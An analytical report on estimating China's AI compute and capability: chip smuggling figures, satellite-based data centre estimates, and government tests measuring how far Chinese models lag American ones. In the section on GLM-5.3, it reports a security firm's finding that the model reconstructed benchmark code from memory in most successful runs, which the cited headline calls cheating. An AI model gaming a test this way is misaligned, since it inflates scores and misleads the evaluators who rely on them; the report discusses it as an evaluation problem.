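Two earlier estimates reached similar totals. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch compares both with its own figures, though its version of the 2024 estimate is slightly lower than the published one. The brackets show 90% ranges.

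| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), Grunewald and Fist | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), both combined | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the 2024 figure, and Epoch took its vendor count and its basic range of sales per vendor from the same paper. Epoch also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments on its report. All three estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations, so if The Wall Street Journal's count of distributors was badly wrong, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch's diversion estimate adds much new evidence, and it depends on the guessed detection rate.

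Over the two years, Epoch's estimate is about 23% higher than the earlier estimates in number of chips, but about 47% higher in computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch assumes that around half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and it counts each B200 as about two and a half H100s. The Supermicro case and the Financial Times report both support a large share of newer chips, so this is one of the better-founded differences between the estimates.

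Such estimates can change a lot. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought a concerted smuggling effort would have a 50% chance of bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times higher. They also gave only a 20% chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were a major route in 2024, alongside the small vendors. Megaspeed, the second-largest case in Epoch's list, is a cloud company. If its missing chips did go to China, that route was more important than they expected, though perhaps not until 2025.

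### Purchase records and staged inspections

Chinese purchasing documents provide evidence separate from the newspaper reports. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

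C4ADS's findings are good evidence that restricted chips are reaching Chinese buyers, but they reveal little about the total. At the universities' average price of about $30,000, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch's estimate. C4ADS is surely right that its figures are too low, because it counted only chips named in the documents, but it can't show whether the true total is ten times higher or a thousand.

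Some of the university chips may not have been smuggled. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* includes examples such as four A100s bought by a state research institute and a tender for two A800s. Nvidia could legally sell A100s to China until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023, so a reseller might have been selling stock bought before those dates.

Inspections are weaker evidence because smugglers prepare for them, and a visit shows only where the chips are that day. Grunewald and Fist cite a case from The Information in which a Chinese company ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, then rented space in a data centre so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the chips there. The chips went to China some weeks later.

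Checking serial numbers would help inspectors only if the labels were genuine. A smuggler could copy the numbers from real servers onto dummies, ship the servers to China, and show the dummies to inspectors. German factories numbered their tanks to keep track of spare parts and had little reason to falsify the sequence, but smugglers have a reason to falsify serial numbers because they know inspectors will check them.

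### From smuggled chips to China's computing power

China also has computing power from chips that it bought legally or made itself. Epoch estimates that the alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of that computing power, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e gives a total of nearly 1.9 million, of which about 35% was smuggled. At the low end of Epoch's range, the total would be 1.5 million and the smuggled share 19%; at the high end, they would be 2.8 million and 57%. Epoch also estimates that 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's stock, so China would have about 8% or 9% of it in total.

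The figure for legal and domestic chips is uncertain too. Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced two to three million processor dies for Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so if a quarter of the chips fail during packaging, those dies would make between 750,000 and 1.1 million working chips. The gap between those figures is not much smaller than Epoch's estimate of all the chips smuggled in two years.

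None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in China, somebody broke the export rules, but a Chinese laboratory could train much the same models by renting them in another Asian country, possibly without breaking any rule. Estimates of what China's laboratories can do therefore depend less on where the chips are than on who is using them.

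A national total is also a poor guide to how much computing power any one laboratory has. Epoch notes that 660,000 H100e is comparable to what the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. But xAI can plan its chips around a few large projects, while smugglers have sold theirs to many different buyers in batches of dozens, hundreds or thousands. Chips in separate places are hard to combine for one training run, and some may sit idle for lack of electricity or networking equipment, much as V-1 parts piled up for lack of sheet metal. Still, a laboratory can do important work with a small share of the total. The single order that went through Malaysia contained more chips than the 2,048 that DeepSeek says it used to train V3.

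## Estimating computing power from satellite images of data centres

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how many chips a data centre holds, which chip sales figures don't show. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a building with tens of thousands of chips needs large outdoor machines to remove it. Epoch AI counts these machines in the images and estimates the number of chips from them. Its database covered about 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the share at 15% in November 2025.

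### From fans to chips

Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or permits, then look for it in satellite images. A modern AI data centre has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby, while a warehouse of the same size mostly has loading bays. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* expresses doubt that analysts could reliably find data centres in images without knowing roughly where to look.

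The next step is to identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. Epoch has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can use these features to predict how much heat a unit removes. For example, one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

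The cooling also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies, so Epoch divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get IT power, the electricity available to the computers. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

Suppose an analyst sees four towers of the Omaha type beside a new building and believes that it contains Nvidia's B200 chips:

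| Step | Conversion | Source of the factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat removed | 4 towers × 30.1 MW | Epoch's model of the Omaha towers | 120 MW |
| IT power | ÷ 1.2 | Assumed, within Epoch's limits | 100 MW |
| Chips | ÷ 2,088 watts per chip | Nvidia's rating of 1,200 watts × Epoch's overhead of 1.74 | 48,000 chips |
| Compute | × 2.5 H100e per chip | Nvidia's ratings for 8-bit arithmetic | 121,000 H100e |

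The factor of 1.2 is the least certain. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and the power of the whole facility. By default, Epoch assumes that the whole facility needs 1.4 times IT power, or 1.2 times for large companies such as Google and Amazon. For a smaller company, the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power should therefore be between 1 and 1.4, and 1.2 is the midpoint. The whole facility in the example would need about 140 MW.

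### How far off the estimate could be

Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what Epoch's model predicts, partly because an image doesn't show how fast the fans run. The site in the example could therefore have 50 to 200 MW of IT power and 61,000 to 242,000 H100 equivalents.

Epoch says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact, and elsewhere they were 77% to 118% of another reference figure. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Epoch adjusted the model to fit the reference data after first finding larger errors, and some of the reference figures are also estimates. Epoch's further analysis suggests that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which would put the example at 71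 to 140 MW and 86,000 to 169,000 H100e.

These ranges do not account for misidentified equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for water-cooled towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

Other documents can narrow the range. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough to run the whole site, though the largest AI data centres increasingly install less backup capacity. The grid connection can also limit how much power the site can use. If the utility in the example had agreed to supply only 150 MW, the site could run at most 107 MW of IT equipment, which would rule out much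 of the upper half of the range. A company's statement about how many chips it has installed is even more useful, if true, because analysts can then skip the cooling model.

Epoch had six sources on the total power of the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, yet the highest figure was 37% above the lowest. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

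### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation used two sites to test what satellite images can add to company announcements. The first is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024. The Federation compared Khazna's statements with eight images, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2, a free European satellite service whose pixels are ten metres across.

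Khazna was right when it announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Steel can go up quickly, so the later images are stronger evidence against this claim. Builders still seemed to be laying concrete in late May and June, and the frame was only nearing completion on 22 August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

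Khazna had also said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it gave a completion date of December 2026 for an "initial project phase", which the Federation considers much more realistic. An analyst who relied on the first date would have credited the Emirates with 100 MW of AI capacity at least a year too early.

At the second site, xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the images conflicted with permits rather than announced dates. The Federation reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines, and by then xAI had permission for 15 permanent ones. The turbines also weaken the argument from grid connections, because a site that generates its own electricity can use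 more than the utility supplies.

The same October image shows three substations. The local utility had labelled two of them in 2024, one as 8 MW and the other as a planned 150 MW. The third is about as large as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The estimate was broadly right, but the analyst did not have to rely on the image alone, because the utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI wanted another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Epoch's method gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus. That range includes the published 300 MW, but it is so wide that the match is only weak evidence of the method's accuracy.

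### Chinese sites

Epoch AI lists the types of evidence behind each estimate, and the lists are shorter for data centres in China. Its *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings. *Huawei Horinger*, on a site in Inner Mongolia, lists company disclosures but no filings, and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another site in the region, lists neither. Chinese operators also often put substations inside buildings, which hides the transformers from satellites.

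Uncertainty about chip types matters more than the missing permits. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and its pages on the two Chinese sites.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | mainly Nvidia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Amazon New Carlisle (Indiana) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C (estimated) | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
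| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B (estimated) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system draws nearly 600 kilowatts, about four times as much as the comparable Nvidia system. In the worked example, 100 MW would support about 121,000 H100e with Nvidia's chips but only 56,000 at the VNET site's ratio. An analyst who did not know which chips were inside, and whose power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, could only narrow the total to between 40,000 and 169,000 H100e.

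At Horinger the assumption about chips is fairly safe, since Huawei owns the site and makes its own chips. Epoch estimates that the three operating AI buildings have about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by that measure, but 18% of its IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* breaks the total down into about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. These figures come from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, because nobody has counted the chips on site.

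Epoch's figures for Horinger also depend on how full the buildings are. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the campus up to 286 MW of IT power for AI, while Epoch's directory gives 216 MW once a fourth building opens. The directory multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area, and this accounts for almost all of the difference. Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than that. With every rack in use, the three working buildings would have about 107,000 H100e.

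Epoch checked the 286 MW estimate against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Xataka doesn't say whether Epoch had converted those capacities to IT power. If it had not, the check is weaker, because 286 MW of computers would need about 343 MW in total even at Epoch's lower default, which is more than the substation could supply.

Epoch leaves out the campus's northern zone because it lacks the dense cooling that AI chips need. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many kinds of users, but Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for large AI models, which suggests that much of the campus is for AI.

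The VNET site is harder to judge because Epoch had to estimate the chip type. It names ByteDance as the owner of the chips and the user of the site, but marks both as "speculative". If ByteDance had filled the buildings with Nvidia chips, smuggled or otherwise, the same 221 MW could power around 267,000 H100e, more than twice the published estimate.

Epoch lists a single figure for each site. Its general error factor of 1.4 gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e for Horinger and 88,000 to 172,000 for the VNET site, if Epoch has identified the chips correctly. The error may be larger for Chinese sites, since most of the sites in Epoch's database are American. The two single figures add up to 204,000 H100e, about a tenth of what Epoch's chip figures imply China had at the end of 2025.

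Accounts of a third site in Inner Mongolia, the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, conflict on its capacity and opening date. Its developer, Envision, announced that it had entered operation on 6 August 2026 and would eventually reach 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, found a first phase of 120 MW in September, with the rest still under construction and a plan for up to 800 MW of IT power. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which relays a study of satellite images by Al Jazeera, puts the delivery of a first phase of almost 200 MW to customers in late October. Some sources may be counting the whole facility and others only the computers, but that would not explain the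 difference between August and October.

Galaxy might also be difficult for Epoch's cooling model. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that Galaxy's air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop, so it has no conventional central chiller plant. Some outdoor equipment still has to remove the heat, but a model based on standard products may misjudge how much heat that equipment removes.

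National totals are less certain than estimates for single sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) say in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 facilities, but this total is not limited to AI data centres, and their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data.

### Telling whether a site is running

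A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips. Ordinary satellite images give some clues about whether it is operating. The satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. At Horinger, Epoch counted the first building as operational in June 2025 because it saw such smears on some of the fans. In March 2026, images showed water vapour above that building's towers but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. Epoch therefore waited until May to count the second one.

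Analysts have to judge how much visible activity is enough to count a building as operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* credits two buildings with 133 MW because many of their fans were turning and there were cars at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports motion smears on only a few fans and credits the site with 0 MW. For the VNET site, Epoch assumed that each building opened three months after construction finished, rather than dating the openings from direct signs of activity.

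Thermal images should be better evidence, because they record heat, but few people have tried them on data centres. Friedland (2025) shows thermal images of the QTS data centre in Atlanta, taken by the American satellite Landsat 8 in the first half of 2022. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of about 100 metres, so a large data hall covers only a few pixels, too few to distinguish one cooling unit from another.

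The British company SatVu can see much more detail. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes its 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas. SatVu says the image captures cooling systems, substations and other heavily loaded equipment at work, and its business development chief said such data shows activity "as it occurs — not weeks later". SatVu released the image in December 2025 but probably took it in 2023, before the satellite failed.

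SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. In May it released pictures of facilities in Cuba, India and Australia. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that one showed reduced activity at an Indian oil refinery, which suggests the satellite could also distinguish a busy data centre from an idle one. Converting the heat readings into megawatts would be harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 lacks the pair of longer infrared wavelengths that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. Moisture affects readings over land too, though an analyst could still compare two parts of the same picture.

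Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones to check whether American sites are running. A drone would show more than a satellite, but nobody could openly fly one over a rival's data centre.

### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect measurement of capacity would not show how much of it the owner uses. Epoch AI says that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Analysts also may not know who is using the computing power, since AI companies often rent it under secret contracts.

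The images also do not show what the users are computing. A chip gives off heat whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the same fans remove that heat. Repeated thermal images might reveal the daily rise and fall in customer demand, unless the company fills the quiet hours with training or experiments.

Two reported Chinese projects show how much estimates depend on sources other than satellite images. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them to run its models for customers and has no current plans to train on them. The developer Z.ai has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre for training its GLM models, according to Tom's Hardware. Both accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and a satellite image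 of either site could not confirm them.

DeepSeek could also change its mind and use the chips for training. At the rate Epoch assumes for the 950DT, 160,000 of them would equal about 78,000 H100s. If they ran as efficiently as the H800s that DeepSeek says it used for V3, they could repeat that model's pre-training in about a day and a half. It would probably take longer in practice, because a company that builds for customers may not pay for the fast connections that training needs. Even so, DeepSeek could finish the training between two satellite images, and the building would look the same in both.

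## How many months behind: testing Chinese models from outside

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their leading models, so anyone, including foreign governments, can download the models and test them on their own machines. Testers usually express the result as a capability lag, the time between one side reaching a given test score and the other side reaching it. In 2026, testers estimated that leading Chinese models were anywhere from two to more than seven months behind, and their estimates for a single model sometimes varied that widely.

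### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and reproduced the score. It then compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine tests in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by V4 Pro and the two stronger American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

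| Field | Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (partly estimated) | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
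| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in science or mathematics. Someone who used only those two fields would have called the models roughly equal, and Opus 4.6 was about two months old. DeepSeek's own results gave a similar impression. CAISI read them as placing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while its own tests placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. (DeepSeek's public admission that it trailed by three to six months was more modest than its test results.)

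DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have dropped those on which V4 Pro did well. It could still have favoured some kinds of test from the start, and outsiders cannot check the private tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave some grounds for that suspicion when NIST published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, saying it made clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's later findings were more favourable to Chinese developers, so it probably does not simply report what the commerce secretary would like.

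### From scores to months

The simplest way to turn a score difference into a lag is to divide it by the speed at which the best score is rising:

**lag = score gap ÷ yearly rise in the best score**

If the best score on an index rises 15 points a year, a model 5 points behind lags by 4 months. If the best score rises only 10 points a year, the same gap means a 6-month lag.

CAISI first has to combine its tests into one score. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

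**pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

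The eight months come from matching V4 Pro with an older American model of similar ability. Dividing the gap in scores by the monthly rate of American progress gives the same figure only if that rate is steady, which it had not been. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American score rose by 199 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, or 33 a month. It then rose by 261 points in the two months to GPT-5.5, or about 130 a month. V4 Pro's 460-point gap with GPT-5.5 is 14 months at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one. "Eight months behind" therefore describes the age of V4 Pro's American equivalent, not how long DeepSeek will take to match GPT-5.5.

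The uneven pace may also explain a dispute over whether the gap is growing. The Decoder contrasts CAISI's chart, in which American models pull away, with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant. But CAISI also writes that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Both views could be right, because a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in points when the leader speeds up.

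The scale used to compare scores also matters. A rise from 50% to 55% and one from 90% to 95% count equally in an average of percentages, but the first multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2 and the second by more than two.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, equivalent to less than a month of progress even at the slower rate. That margin covers only statistical error, not the choice of tests, which changed the estimated lag by six months.

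### Prompts, private questions and memory

CAISI's next major test was of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 solved 96% to 99% of the problems when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A fall from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of success from about 32:1 to 9:1, so a tester who left the prompt out might conclude that the model was months further behind in mathematics.

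GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test built from real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, it scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Private questions are more trustworthy because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. But PortBench also involves different work, rewriting a whole program in another language. GLM-5.2 may be worse at that, so the difference between the two gaps does not measure how much familiar questions raised its public score.

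The security company Irregular tested directly whether Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was already familiar with the code used to test it. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs, the model used the remembered code only to confirm what it had already found. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this use of memory inflates scores on both sides and does not necessarily make the lag look smaller.

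GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once each, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The model is less likely to have relied on memorised code in these attacks, because it had to move through a network and recover from failed steps.

### Rival estimates

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates the lag in cyber skills separately, at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a group of simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

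The table sets these results beside the others. Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Model | Tester and field | American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
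| V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | closed-model frontier | 6–7 months |

The British headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag leaves out V4 Pro's result on the simulated network. V4 Pro did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks, so the lag on that test must be more than seven months.

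Some of these differences come from the test methods. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but this is poor evidence that the gap narrowed, because the tests changed. The July tests left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weaker fields, and added a test of building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The British institute's results are better evidence of change over time because it limited the comparison to 70 tasks that it could also compare with earlier results.

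The estimated lag also depends on how the budget is set. UK AISI gave each model the same number of tokens on the simulated network, but at list prices a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times, which would shorten the lag on any task where one success in many attempts is enough.

Both Chinese models appear to come closer to the frontier on short problems than on long attacks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stalled. The British testers treat the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because they have fewer networks to test on, and they cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Still, the pattern fits PortBench, where both Chinese models also did badly on a longer piece of work.

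The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that one could put the model 4 to 7 months behind, but he treats its test scores as a ceiling on how good it is, because open models tend to be worse in most other respects. UK AISI, by contrast, thinks its method slightly *underestimates* open models, since it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. The two claims are compatible because Mowshowitz is talking about general usefulness and UK AISI about the best possible score on a cyber task.

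### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which explains that they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on one test, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

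Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, and its lag depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, so it showed no lag there. On ExploitBench, which requires the model to exploit a flaw, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai published these figures itself and deserves some credit for including the unfavorable ExploitBench result.

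Anthropic then ran its own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model from April 2026. A difference of six could easily be chance. The result implies a lag of about four months for this skill. Anthropic had a motive to stress the model's strength, because it competes with Z.ai and was warning about the dangers of open weights, but Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures also show a large improvement over GLM-5.2.

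In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP cited what appears to be the same result in a joint report. The report states that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. That is a fair reading of the exploit tests, but it is less certain for cyber skills in general, because GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

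### Did Chinese developers copy the abilities?

A tester who runs GLM-5.3 learns what the model can do but not how Z.ai achieved this. If a developer trained its model on an American model's answers, the model's test score may overstate what the developer could produce alone.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, Just Security reports. Anthropic said the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese actors of industrial-scale copying but said the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal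 US AI technology* (2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, it alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them calling it the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

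The House committees went further in November and found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They had received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so the company disclosures, the advisory and the House report are not three independent confirmations.

The companies' records are good evidence that somebody queried their models on a large scale, because the queries arrived on their own servers, but much weaker evidence of how much the Chinese models gained. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens (a guess), the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to supply most of a model's knowledge. It could still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less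 data and a few good examples of reasoning or coding can improve a model substantially.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model, and says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". This doesn't rule out copying, since copied answers would help most in post-training.

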